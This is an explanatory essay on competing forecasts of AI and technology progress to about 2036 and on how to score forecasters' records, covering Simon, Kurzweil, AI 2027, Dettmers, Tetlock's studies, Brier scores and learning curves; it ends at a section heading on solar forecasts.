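# AI Breakthroughs or Physical Constraints: Forecasting the Coming Decade Under Competing Outlooks

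## What do the three views of the coming decade claim?

Long-range technology forecasters try to estimate what machines will be able to do, what they will cost and how soon they will change the way people live. Forecasts for the years to about 2036 fall into three broad groups. Techno-optimists expect invention and falling costs to keep overcoming scarcity, at a fast but not runaway pace. Singularity forecasters expect AI to improve AI, so that progress accelerates far beyond past rates. Physical realists expect energy, materials, the physics of machines and construction times to limit how fast the world can change. Each outlook is a set of assumptions about what drives the future, and it determines what forecasters measure and which trends they extend.

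People with different outlooks can draw opposite forecasts from the same facts. In 1980 a US government report on the year 2000 warned that, "barring revolutionary advances in technology", life for most people would be more precarious by then. A Mercatus Center paper compares the report's summary with a reply by the economist Julian Simon and the futurist Herman Kahn, who rewrote it to reverse each conclusion. Much of the disagreement was about technology. The report's forecast left out revolutionary advances as exceptions, while Simon expected steady invention to continue.

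That dispute concerned food, fuel and metals, while today's is about AI, which by December 2026 has begun to speed up its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues report in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026) that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, recently estimated that the developer Anthropic is making AI progress about twice as fast as it did historically. METR guessed that AI accounts for some 80% of the acceleration.

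### Techno-optimists

Simon, who taught at the University of Maryland, judged scarcity by price. If copper were running out in any sense that matters to people, they would have to work more hours to buy it, but over two centuries the hours needed had fallen. *Resources and Population*, his 1996 article for physicists, explains that more people and higher incomes raise demand and therefore prices, which leads people to look for new supplies and substitutes. Most fail, but the few who succeed leave everyone better off than if the shortage had never come. Simon had a standing offer to bet a week's or a month's pay that any trend in material welfare would improve, with the other side choosing the trend, the country and the year.

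In Reason's *Does Doom Loom?* (1984), Simon conceded that nobody can prove by deduction that the present is not a turning point, and he gave the example of a long trend that did reverse, the number of horses in the United States. He still argued for extending past trends, using an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Societies whose habits used up their resources died out, so the survivors have habits (trade, schools, laboratories) that create more than they consume.

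This supports a forecast over generations, but it doesn't show how long any one shortage will last, and Simon didn't claim that it did. The Cato Institute's *Simon Abundance Index* quotes his 1981 book *The Ultimate Resource*, in which he wrote that human responses to shortage, "after an adjustment period, leave us better off than before the problem arose". That adjustment period matters little over a century, but it may largely determine what happens over ten years.

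The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen turned the same conviction into a political programme in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023). He names three sources of growth: more people, more natural resources and better technology. Populations in rich countries are shrinking, and he grants that the use of natural resources has sharp limits, "both real and political", so he concludes that only technology can be a permanent source of growth. Like Simon, he measures abundance by falling prices. He wants advances in intelligence and energy to reinforce each other until physical goods cost as little as pencils, and he would raise the whole world to rich-country energy use and then multiply that a thousandfold. He gives no dates, so little of this can be scored.

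Peter Diamandis, who founded the XPRIZE competitions, gives dates for his forecasts and has a method for deriving them. In *We Are as Gods*, Diamandis and Kotler (2026) define an exponential technology as one that regularly doubles in performance while its price drops. Their model is Moore's law, chip engineer Gordon Moore's observation that the number of components on a chip was doubling at a steady rate. They argue that a technology improves at the pace of computing once engineers can express it in computer code, and they apply this to robotics, 3D printing and biotechnology as well as to software.

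This argument depends mostly on progress in software carrying over to physical products, which is also its weakest part. Its proponents' main example is a retinal implant that, by their account, improved trial patients' vision from 20/450 to 20/160 on average. The device is remarkable, but each one takes a surgeon about eighty minutes to implant, and the chip improvements described by Moore's law don't shorten the operation.

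### Singularity forecasters

The British statistician I. J. Good (1965) supplied the central argument in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, it could design a better machine, which could design an even better one. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century.

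The argument shows that improvement could continue without people, but not that it would speed up. That depends on whether each improvement makes the next one easier to find by more than the remaining problems get harder. Most of the serious disagreement about the singularity is about this question.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, popularised the term "singularity". In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) used it for the point at which superhuman intelligence takes over progress and human models of the future stop working. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030, so the range he gave ends this decade. He distinguished his outlook from ordinary techno-optimism by treating superhuman intelligence as essential to the singularity. Without it, he foresaw only a glut of technical riches that society never properly absorbs.

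He based his dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. In the failure he described, hardware performance would level off, nothing would "wake up", and people would be left with some very powerful machines but no runaway. Evidence that chip progress is slowing would therefore weaken a singularity forecast based on this reasoning.

The best-known singularity forecasts today come from the AI Futures Project, a research group that includes former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) predicted that superhuman AI would have a larger impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution had, and gave a scenario in dated steps so that others could check it. The group now thinks AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown.

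Ray Kurzweil, the inventor and futurist, belongs to both camps. He extends smooth curves of computing price and performance, as a techno-optimist does, and arrives at a singularity. Andreessen cites Kurzweil's "Law of Accelerating Returns", the idea that technological advances speed up further advances. Diamandis (2025), in *What you missed from the Abundance Summit*, quotes Kurzweil as expecting about as much progress between 2025 and 2035 as in the previous hundred years. That is far faster than Simon's curves imply, but Kurzweil still describes a future that people could predict, which Vinge thought impossible.

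Diamandis has moved the same way. In *Solve Everything*, The Innermost Loop's announcement of their book, Diamandis and Alexander Wissner-Gross treat the arrival of superintelligence as settled and propose to aim "the Singularity" at every major human problem by 2035. It is therefore safer to label particular forecasts than people.

### Training compute and effective compute

Both groups of AI forecasters rely on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. It is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. Kokotajlo and colleagues put GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, at 3 × 10²³ FLOP. A machine doing a billion operations a second would need nearly ten million years to do that many. They put GPT-4, from 2023, at 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 67 times as much, and gave the fictional model in their scenario 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 200 times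 as much as GPT-4.

Raw operations miss half of what has happened, because researchers also find methods that reach the same result with less arithmetic. Effective compute corrects for this:

effective compute = training compute × gain in algorithmic efficiency since a chosen starting date

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) forecast when programming will be automated. They estimate how much effective compute it would take to produce an AI that a leading company would rather keep than its human software engineers, and when developers will reach that amount. Effective compute is the number of operations used in training, adjusted for improvements in training methods. For example, if a developer uses 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP on a training run with a method that needs half as many operations as the old one, the run counts as 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute, measured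 against the old method.

A developer can raise effective compute by buying chips and power, or by finding better algorithms for the chips it already has. Power shortages directly affect hardware purchases, but they affect the search for algorithms only indirectly, by limiting the computing available for researchers' experiments.

### Physical realists and their three claims

People who speak of physical limits often run together three claims that rest on different evidence.

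The resource-limits claim, the broadest of the three, is that the whole economy will run short of what it consumes. Its best-known form is in *The Limits to Growth* (1972), in which Donella Meadows, Dennis Meadows, Jørgen Randers and William Behrens used a computer model to trace how growing population and industry could strain land, minerals and the planet's capacity to absorb pollution. Simon spent much of his career answering this claim. It has little to do with AI, and the relevant evidence is long-run raw-material prices, food per person and life expectancy.

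The much narrower chip-physics claim is that computing hardware is close to the best that physics allows. Its most forceful advocate, Tim Dettmers, builds AI systems himself. *My Journey Towards Coding Agents* (Dettmers, 2026) describes how he and a small team at the Allen Institute for AI trained coding agents, starting with just 32 graphics processors (GPUs, the chips that do most AI computation). Seven weeks before publishing it, he argued in *Why AGI Will Not Happen* (AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do everything people can) that the resources needed to move data around a chip leave GPUs little room to improve, and that developers had one or perhaps two years of scaling left.

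Dettmers accepts that AI is useful. He called the current build-out of data centres reasonable, and in January 2026 he told his readers that agents should write more than 90% of code and text.

The delay claim holds that construction and supply set the pace even where no ultimate limit is near. The energy scholar Vaclav Smil has made an economy-wide version of this claim for decades. He points out that past shifts between energy sources took generations, and that modern life depends on huge tonnages of cement, steel, plastics and ammonia, which no one can replace as quickly as software. The investor Jeffrey Wu applied the idea to AI in a December 2025 column in the Taipei Times. He wrote that Northern Virginia, the world's largest cluster of data centres, had in effect used up its available grid capacity, and that utilities in Arizona, Georgia and Ohio were warning that new substations might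 take almost a decade.

Forecasters call this wait a lead time, the delay between ordering something, such as a turbine or a grid connection, and being able to use it. At Wu's upper figure, a substation ordered today would start operating around the end of the period these forecasts cover.

Americans use an average of about 1.4 kilowatts of electricity each over the year, counting homes, offices and factories. A gigawatt, or 1,000 megawatts, therefore covers about 700,000 people, a city somewhat smaller than San Francisco. Wu puts a single data-centre campus at 300 to 500 megawatts and expects demand from all US data centres to rise from roughly 35 gigawatts to 78 by 2035. That increase would match the consumption of about 30 million people.

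A long lead time for power slows AI only if power is the binding constraint, meaning the input whose shortage limits output at a given time. A company that has power but no chips, for example, gains nothing from a new substation. Binding constraints also move. Wu expects developers to respond to the shortage in Virginia by building in the American Midwest, Scandinavia, the Middle East and western China, which he thinks will redirect the constraint more than remove it.

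The techno-optimist argument that raw materials have become cheaper over two centuries is a good answer to the resource-limits claim, but it doesn't address the delay claim. Copper can be cheap and plentiful while a transformer made from it arrives four years late. Simon's theory even predicts such episodes, which are his adjustment periods. If the chip-physics claim is true, delays matter more, because a developer who cannot buy better chips has to buy more chips, along with the buildings and power to run them. Even if all three claims are true of hardware, better algorithms could keep effective compute rising for some years.

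### Three questions inside one

"Which will dominate, breakthroughs or constraints?" sounds like one question, and people answer it as if it were. It contains at least three.

The AI Futures Project expects AI capability to rise faster than it has recently. Dettmers does not expect it to sustain even its recent rate.

The leading singularity forecasters already accept a good part of the physical realists' case that supply will slow AI progress. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) said that they expect slower growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers, and therefore slower progress, before counting the work that AI does on AI. They think automated research will outweigh these constraints. The two camps disagree about the size of these effects, so evidence that constraints exist does not favor either side.

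Some people who are bullish on AI are cautious about how fast it will change the physical economy. Forecasters use this term for farms, factories, hospitals, transport and building, where output is more than information. In an interview recounted in the newsletter Understanding AI, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, expects AI agents to improve a great deal over the decade. He also expects their effect to blend into the ordinary growth curve, as he says the effects of computers and the iPhone did.

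The newsletter's author adds the economist Paul David's example of the electric motor, which went on sale in the 1880s but wasn't widely used in factories until the 1920s. Factory owners had laid out their buildings around a single steam-driven shaft, and they gained little from motors until they redesigned the floor. Wu sees something similar in large banks, whose security rules exclude the most advanced models by requiring software to run on the banks' own premises, cut off from outside networks.

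The answer may also differ by industry. Belshaw, in *The world is rarely as neat as any scenario*, quotes the technology publisher Tim O'Reilly and his colleague Mike Loukides, who think AI could reach something like AGI in coding, text and video while remaining an ordinary technology for physical tasks.

Because the three questions are separate, the answers can combine in ways that fit no single outlook. Better algorithms could make AI far more capable than human researchers on hardware that hardly grows, while house-building and surgery change little over the decade. Or capability could stall in 2027, as Dettmers expects, and offices and factories could still change over the next ten years as companies learn to use the models they already have.

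## How can the record of a whole outlook be scored?

An outlook is harder to score than a weather forecaster, who states a chance of rain for tomorrow and can be checked by tomorrow night. An outlook doesn't yield a forecast until somebody adds assumptions about dates, prices or politics. If that forecast fails, whoever made it can blame an added assumption and keep the outlook.

Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania, began scoring experts' forecasts in 1984. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (2023), by Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, uses the philosopher Imre Lakatos's terms to describe schools of thought. Each school has a hard core of beliefs and a protective belt of secondary hypotheses that absorb the blame for failures. The paper applies these terms to scholars who disagree over whether long-range forecasting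 is possible. It concludes that no evidence could refute either camp because neither had said how much evidence would change its mind.

The outlooks on the coming decade have similar protection. Simon's followers can always call an eight-year shortage a long adjustment period. When forecasts have no dates, scorers sometimes have to supply them, as the consultancy Arb Research did when it assessed the non-fiction predictions of three science-fiction writers, Isaac Asimov, Arthur C. Clarke and Robert Heinlein. Holden Karnofsky, who commissioned the work, reports in *The Track Record of Futurists Seems ... Fine* that most of the predictions had no clear date. Arb generally gave these the average time span of the same writer's dated predictions, which is sensible but means that the scorers supplied part of the forecast.

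Vague wording can change a score just as much. Arb judged 23 of Asimov's long-range predictions correct, 29 incorrect and 14 ambiguous or near misses. Asimov scores 44% if those 14 are left out, 35% if they count as misses and 56% if they count as hits.

Scorers can also affect the result by choosing how to divide predictions into separate claims. "Computers will be tiny, cheap and everywhere" can count as one prediction or three, and a scorer who favors the forecaster will count three if all the parts came true. Reviewers have divided Ray Kurzweil's forecasts for 2009 into 108, 147 and 172 claims, with very different results.

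Judging an outlook by its most famous forecasters makes the sample worse, because they were probably lucky. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, 2010) used a formal model, two laboratory experiments and a set of professional forecasts to show that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgement. NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* explains that forecasters who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. They are therefore also more likely to have predicted an extreme event that does happen.

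Finally, the outlooks make claims about different things. If a singularity forecaster were right about every AI benchmark and a physical realist were right about every substation, we couldn't use their records to decide which of them to believe about 2036.

### A scoring procedure

To score fairly, a scorer has to make most of the decisions before looking at any results. The scorer first chooses whose claims to count, using a rule that ignores whether their predictions came true. Karnofsky picked his three writers because people already called them the "Big Three" of science fiction, and Arb left out their fiction, which had made them famous. The scorer then collects every claim those people attached a date to, including the dull ones, and decides how to split compound claims before anyone rates them.

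Each claim also needs a resolution criterion, a rule for deciding whether it came true. Tetlock and colleagues use a "clairvoyance test", under which someone who could see the future should be able to judge the claim without asking what any word means. "US output per hour will grow by more than 4% a year on average from 2030 to 2035, according to official figures" passes this test, but "AI will transform the economy" does not.

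Many older claims are too vague to score as written. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014), in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions*, advise scorers to look for the most reasonable testable version, and warn them against overstating an opponent's claim or understating a friend's. If an outcome is still in dispute, the scorer can calculate the result both ways. Tetlock and colleagues did this for India's nuclear status, because critics could say India was already a declared nuclear power before its 1998 tests. The choice did not change the five-year scores of experts or non-experts.

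People outside the dispute should then rate each claim without knowing who made it. Two or more raters should judge the same claims, so that readers can see how often the raters disagree. *Quantifying the Unquantifiable*, the first chapter of Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, describes what happens when each side scores itself. After the invasion of Iraq turned up no weapons of mass destruction, some supporters of the war said the search needed more time, and others said the weapons had gone to Syria. Still others admitted the error but called it the right mistake to make.

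A hit rate means little without some measure of how difficult the predictions were. Heinlein was right on 19 of the 60 predictions that Arb could resolve, but some of those 19 were predictions that nobody would invent time travel. He was right on only 1 of the 17 that Arb rated difficult.

The usual remedy is to compare the forecaster with a simple baseline, such as "the trend continues" or "nothing changes". A fair scorer reports both comparisons, because each baseline favors some outlooks over others. In a period of steady growth, "nothing changes" is easy to beat, which makes techno-optimists look more skilled than they are. "The trend continues" is close to what many techno-optimists already forecast, so they can hardly beat it even when they are right. Singularity forecasters and physical realists, who often predict a break in the trend, score much worse than this baseline until the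 break comes.

The scorer should record the direction and size of each error as well. Otherwise a forecast that was two years early counts the same as one that was forty years early. Errors in quantities are better measured as ratios than as differences. If data centres use 40 gigawatts, a forecast of 80 was too high by a factor of two, and a forecast of 20 was too low by the same factor. When an outlook's errors nearly all run in one direction, readers can correct for them, for instance by adding a few years to its dates, but they can't do this when the errors scatter in both directions.

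Comparing outlooks also requires shared questions, which even professional comparisons can lack. *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* (Harford, 2026) reports that the best AI forecasting systems score 68.8 on the ForecastBench index, while superforecasters, people with an unusually good forecasting record, score 68.9. But the superforecasters answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now, so the comparison depends on a statistical adjustment for difficulty.

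Tetlock and colleagues suggest that rival schools of thought nominate tough but fair questions for each other and state in advance how far the answers would change their views. Suppose singularity forecasters give some event a 50% chance of happening by 2030 and physical realists give it 10%. If it happens, the evidence favours the singularity outlook by five to one. If it doesn't, the evidence favours the realists by 90 to 50, or 1.8 to one. A single question like this is more informative than dozens on which the camps agree.

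### The Brier score and the skill score

Counting hits ignores how confident the forecaster was. The Brier score takes confidence into account by measuring the gap between the stated probability and what happened, where the outcome is 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = average of (stated probability − outcome)²

Lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and someone who is always certain and always wrong scores 1. The skill score compares this result with a baseline's:

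skill score = 1 − (forecaster's Brier score ÷ baseline's Brier score)

A positive skill score means that the forecaster did better than the baseline, and a negative score means that the forecaster did worse. Tetlock's percentages are also relative. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, when he says that one group did 30% better than another, he seems to mean that its Brier score was 30% lower.

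A small example uses ten inventions that might reach the market within a decade. In the past, about three in ten such inventions did, so the baseline gives each a 30% chance. This time, four of the ten reach the market.

A bold forecaster says that five of ten developments will certainly arrive, and three of them do. He says the other five certainly won't, and one does. He has seven hits, which add 0 each, and three misses, which add 1 each, so his Brier score is 3 ÷ 10 = 0.30.

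A cautious forecaster gives four of ten inventions a 60% chance, and two of them arrive. She gives the other six a 30% chance, and two of those arrive. If a hit is a forecast on the right side of 50%, she has six hits. Her Brier score is (2 × 0.16 + 2 × 0.36 + 2 × 0.49 + 4 × 0.09) ÷ 10 = 0.238.

| Forecaster | Hits out of 10 | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold (100% or 0%) | 7 | 0.300 | −0.20 |
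| Cautious (60% or 30%) | 6 | 0.238 | +0.05 |
| Baseline (30% for all) | 6 | 0.250 | 0 |
| Bold, same choices at 70% or 30% | 7 | 0.210 | +0.16 |

The bold forecaster has the most hits but the worst Brier score. The bottom row shows that he was the better judge of which inventions would arrive. If he had said 70% and 30% instead of 100% and 0%, he would have beaten everyone. He lost the lead only because he was overconfident, and a reader who knows this can still learn from his choices.

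The Brier score penalizes forecasters too lightly for dismissing a rare event that then happens. Giving the event a 1% chance brings a penalty of 0.98, hardly more than the 0.90 for giving it 5%. The logarithmic score is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Under it, the penalties are 4.6 and 3.0, and the penalty grows without limit as the probability approaches zero. Tetlock and colleagues recommend the logarithmic score for catastrophes.

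Forecasts of nuclear war from 1997 illustrate the problem. Experts on the spread of nuclear weapons put the ten-year risk at 5% on average, and non-experts put it at 13%. No war came, so the experts scored better. Had one broken out by 2007, the non-experts would have done better on both scores. Because history ran only once, nobody can tell whether the true risk was tiny or the world was lucky. Forecasts of the singularity pose the same difficulty. Each year without it slightly improves the scores of people who thought it very unlikely, but its arrival could reverse the whole ranking.

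### Tetlock's study of expert judgement

Tetlock ran the largest test of whole styles of thought, from 1984 to 2003. In his own summary, *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, he counts 284 experts, including officials, professors and journalists, whose politics ranged from Marxist to libertarian. They made about 28,000 predictions. *The Guessing Game*, a WNYC Studios interview, gives more than 82,000, probably because most questions asked for three probabilities.

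Jason Collins's review, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, gives a typical question, which asked whether economic growth would be below 1.75%, between 1.75% and 3.25%, or above 3.25%. The expert divided ten points among the three answers. Tetlock then measured calibration (whether events given a 10% chance happened about 10% of the time) and discrimination (whether the expert gave higher chances to things that happened than to things that didn't). He compared these scores with those of an imaginary chimp that gave every answer a one-in-three chance, and of simple rules that projected the recent past forward.

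On average, the experts barely beat random guessing, and they lost to the simple rules. Statistical models did far better. Overcoming Bias' *Foxes vs Hedgehogs* quotes Tetlock's finding that the models explained 47% of the variation in outcomes on average, while the best people struggled to explain more than 20%. Tetlock and colleagues have since complained that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. Collins relays a related objection from the economist Bryan Caplan that the answer options ruled out absurdities, such as growth of a million per cent, which made random guessing more accurate. Neither objection changes the finding that the experts did worse than a rule that predicted "more of the same".

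Education, experience and access to secret information made no significant difference to accuracy, and famous experts did slightly worse. Style of thinking mattered most. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's names for two types of thinker. Hedgehogs apply one big idea to everything, while foxes draw on many ideas and doubt all of them. On a scale where the average expert scores zero and higher is better, hedgehogs scored −0.025, the chimp (random guessing) −0.01, foxes 0.015 and a cautious extrapolation rule 0.035. Hedgehogs did worse inside their own specialities than outside them.

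Hedgehogs also learned less from mistakes. After a surprise, foxes changed their beliefs by 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribes and hedgehogs by 19%. When events proved them right, hedgehogs changed their beliefs by 80% of the prescribed amount and foxes by 60%, according to LeCompte's chapter-by-chapter review, *Expert Political Judgment*.

Tetlock compared optimists and pessimists about growth, whom he called boomsters and doomsters. In a passage from his later book *Superforecasting*, reproduced in Life Itself's *Notes on Tetlock and Gardner's Superforecasting*, the weaker group of forecasters, who organized their thinking around big ideas, includes both people who thought the world was running out of everything and people who thought it could find a cheap substitute for everything. According to the passage, optimism and pessimism did not separate good forecasters from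 bad. Overcoming Bias reports a weak but statistically significant link between accuracy and position on the scale from boomster to doomster, without saying which end did better, and adds that moderates generally beat extremists. The study therefore offers no real support for choosing Simon's outlook over that of *The Limits to Growth*, or the reverse, but it does give a reason to distrust the most extreme advocates of either.

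Some hedgehogs replied that the test was too short and that their big ideas would prove right in time. Collins answers that the hedgehogs believed in different big ideas, so only a few of them could be right in the long run. But he also reports that the hedgehogs' average forecast was about as accurate as the foxes', because the hedgehogs' extreme errors cancelled out.

Most of the questions looked no more than five years ahead and were about politics and economies rather than inventions. Tetlock also asked a few longer-range questions in 1988 and 1997, which he couldn't fully score until 2022. Specialists beat well-educated generalists at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons over 5, 10 and 25 years, but they had no advantage in predicting changes to national borders. Tetlock and colleagues think this is probably because building a bomb relies on well-understood engineering,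 while secession doesn't. By that reasoning, physical realists might forecast power-station construction well but have no special insight into how soon a company will reorganise its offices.

The economist John Kay doubts that scores can capture good judgement on large, open questions. He imagines someone asking on 1 January 1989 whether the Berlin Wall would come down that year. A shrewd observer would have said that it would almost certainly stand, and then described the forces undermining East Germany. That answer would earn a poor Brier score, and the insight would earn no credit. Kay is right about a single question, but someone who understood such forces should, over many questions, assign higher probabilities than the baseline to the upheavals that followed, and would then earn a better score.

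### Right for the wrong reason

A forecast can come true even if the reasoning behind it was wrong. If scaling stopped in 2027 because investors had lost patience, Dettmers's date would be right, but that wouldn't be evidence for his view of chips.

Tetlock and colleagues describe two hypothetical forecasters in 1997. One saw a 90% chance that North Korea would have the bomb within ten years if its regime survived, but only a 20% chance that the regime would survive. The other put those chances at 20% and 90%. Both arrive at an 18% chance of a nuclear-armed North Korea, so they get identical scores even though they disagree about whether the regime would last and whether it would get the bomb if it did. The remedy is to ask forecasters for the intermediate steps and score those too.

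Scorers can do something similar with older forecasts by comparing the argument with later events. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus criticised AI research in 1965, and Armstrong and colleagues judge that he was often right for the right reasons, because he understood how much trouble ambiguity would give computers. He was wrong to conclude that digital computers might be near their limit.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

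In the late 1990s, engineers warned that computers that stored the year as two digits would fail on 1 January 2000. Companies and governments repaired their software and little went wrong, so many people decided the warning had been foolish. A score based only on the outcome would also count the warning as wrong. A better test compares places that made repairs with places that didn't. Some countries that had done far less repair work also had few failures, which suggests that the danger was real in some systems but smaller than the most extreme warnings implied.

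Reactions to a warning can also make the danger worse. Tetlock and colleagues note that if nuclear deterrence is fragile, governments might respond by supporting disarmament or speeding up their own weapons programmes. Optimistic, confident forecasts of AI progress can also attract the money that pays for that progress.

Resource warnings are especially hard to score because Simon's theory already includes people's reaction to scarcity. If a predicted copper shortage never arrives, Simon's followers can say that high prices led to new mines and substitutes, while the person who gave the warning can say that people acted on it. The scorer has to find out who acted, when, and whether they were responding to prices or the warning.

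Writing the condition into the forecast at the start is easier. The AI Futures Project, for example, makes an exception to its 2027 forecast for a substantial deliberate slowdown. Somebody has to define "substantial" before 2027 for this to work. If the slowdown happens, the forecast is void and counts for neither side. Scorers should also publish the number of void forecasts, because an outlook whose predictions are nearly always void has hardly been tested.

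Without such a condition, "it was the right mistake" is a weak defence. Tetlock adjusted his scores for experts who said it was better to be safe than sorry, but the hedgehogs still trailed. Partial credit for near misses helped them, but only implausibly large amounts closed the gap. The experts who asked for that credit seldom gave it to rivals whose predictions had nearly come true.

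## How well have forecasts from technology trends done?

Techno-optimists forecast mainly by extending past trends in cost, such as the cost of a transistor or a watt of solar power. These forecasts are easy to score because each gives a cost for a particular date, and researchers have checked thousands of them. The method has done well for technologies that were already getting cheaper. Broader forecasts of inventions and daily life, many of them based on the same trends, have done worse.

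### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore wrote about components on chips, but forecasters now use "Moore's law" for any cost that falls by a steady percentage each year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(−mt)

The constant m is the annual rate of improvement. At m = 0.1, a technology gets about 10% cheaper every year, no matter how much of it people make.

Theodore Wright proposed a different rule for aircraft in 1936. Wright's law, or the learning curve, ties cost to the number of units that manufacturers have made so far:

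cost = a × (cumulative output)^(−b)

Here a is the cost of the first unit, and b determines how quickly the cost falls. If each doubling of cumulative output cuts the cost by 20%, then 2^(−b) = 0.8, so b is about 0.32. Suppose a battery costs $100 once manufacturers have made a million. It will cost $80 at two million, $64 at four million and $51.20 at eight million. After ten doublings, at just over a billion batteries, it will cost less than $11.

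Each doubling of total production takes more production than the last. A factory that makes a million batteries a year needs one year to go from a total of one million to two million, two more years to reach four million and another four to reach eight million. Unless its annual output grows, its costs fall more and more slowly.

If output grows exponentially, the two laws give the same forecast. For example, when cumulative output doubles every two years, a 20% fall in cost per doubling is also a fall of about 10.6% per year. Output of most technologies has grown roughly exponentially, so the laws are hard to tell apart using past data. The choice between them still matters for policy, because under Moore's law a country can wait for solar power to become cheap, while under Wright's law somebody has to buy the expensive panels first. Way, Ives and colleagues (2022), in *Empirically grounded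 technology forecasts and the energy transition*, prefer Wright's law for this reason. They add that production tends to rise along with research and effort and is easier to measure, but doesn't directly cause costs to fall.

### Tests on past data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, tested six such laws on 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They fitted each law to the data available up to a past year, then compared its forecasts with what happened next. Wright's law did best, with Moore's law close behind. A law based only on annual output, which allows for economies of scale but not for learning, did worse over short horizons.

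One of the six models combined Moore's and Wright's laws. It fitted past costs well, but its forecasts were so erratic that the researchers dropped it from the comparison. Because it could adjust the effects of both time and cumulative production, it had fitted the noise in past costs as well as the trend.

Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between technologies as between laws, and beer, sodium, cane sugar and aluminium were among the easiest to forecast. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) also found Wright's law only slightly more accurate. When one law missed badly, the other usually missed in the same direction, so agreement between them is only weak evidence that a forecast is right.

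A forecaster also needs to know how far a forecast is likely to stray. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift. Each year it moves by a steady amount, plus or minus a random shock. Later years don't undo the shocks, so they add up. In the simplest version of the model:

expected squared error is proportional to h + h²/n

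Here h is the number of years ahead, and n is the number of years of past data. The h term comes from the accumulated shocks. The h²/n term comes from estimating the trend on limited data, since a small mistake in the slope grows with every year of the forecast. With five years of data, the formula gives 1.2 for a forecast one year ahead and 30 for one ten years ahead. The typical error is the square root of the formula's value, so it is five times as large at ten years as at one. Using sixteen years of data instead of five reduces the ten-year error by about a quarter.

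Farmer and Lafond compared the model with more than 6,000 forecasts for 53 technologies. Errors grew with the forecast horizon, as they expected, but were larger than the simple formula implied because good and bad years tend to come in runs. Once the model allowed for this, it closely matched the errors in forecasts up to 20 years ahead. There was some evidence that costs fall slightly more slowly than the trend at horizons beyond 11 years, but few technologies had records long enough to test this.

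Solar panels had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, and Farmer and Lafond expected the fall to continue. They estimated a 5% chance that panels would cost more in 2030 than in 2013. Their model implies that about two-thirds of ten-year forecasts for solar should come within a factor of two of the true price. Forecasts that precise can show that solar will probably become much cheaper, but not whether it will cost 20% less than a rival.

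Experts asked to estimate future costs have usually done worse than trend forecasts. For several decades, forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by a factor of about three. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* describes a 2021 study by Meng and colleagues in which learning curves were more accurate than expert estimates for energy technologies.

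Picking breakthroughs early has not worked well either. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* reviewed the breakthrough technologies chosen by MIT's Technology Review and found that the magazine had forecast poorly. The paper suggests watching for technologies that are already improving fast, as lasers and integrated circuits did for decades.

### Technologies that never got cheaper

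These results apply only to technologies with falling costs. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 that had shown no statistically significant improvement, including crude oil, petrol, gas pipelines and nuclear power. They chose which to drop using the full record, including years that a forecaster at the time could not have seen. Someone forecasting in 1970 would have had to guess which technologies to include, and many people would have included nuclear power.

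Way and colleagues think the vast majority of technologies would not qualify. After inflation, coal costs about what it did in 1890. Mining equipment has improved enormously, but miners have used up the deposits that were easiest to reach, and the two effects have roughly cancelled out. Carbon capture has been in commercial use for 50 years without getting cheaper. In the US, electricity from new nuclear plants became two or three times as expensive.

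Even the technologies that did improve did so at very different rates. In Farmer and Lafond's data, costs fell by about 57% a year for DNA sequencing, 39% for transistors, 11% for polyester fibre and 2% for electric cookers. At those rates, over ten years the cost of a transistor falls by more than 99% and that of an electric cooker by about 18%. The fall in sequencing costs fits Diamandis and Kotler's claim that biotechnology can improve at the pace of computing, but reading a genome is only one step in developing a treatment.

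One way to forecast how quickly a new technology will get cheaper is to look at how it is made. The geothermal paper describes a method by Sievert and colleagues, who asked experts to rate how complex a design is and how much each installation has to be customised, then used those ratings to estimate how quickly costs would fall. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, 83% to 100% of the projected cost range overlapped with the actual costs. Factories make millions of nearly identical solar panels, while builders adapt each nuclear plant to its site and its country's rules. By this reasoning, mass-produced robots should get cheaper much faster than the substations that power their factories.

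Young technologies remain hard to forecast even when forecasters agree on the learning rate. *The structure of technological learning* examines electrolysers, which use electricity to split water into hydrogen and oxygen. Its forecasts depend heavily on whether manufacturers around the world learn from one another's production or learning stays within each region and design.

### Why official forecasts missed solar power

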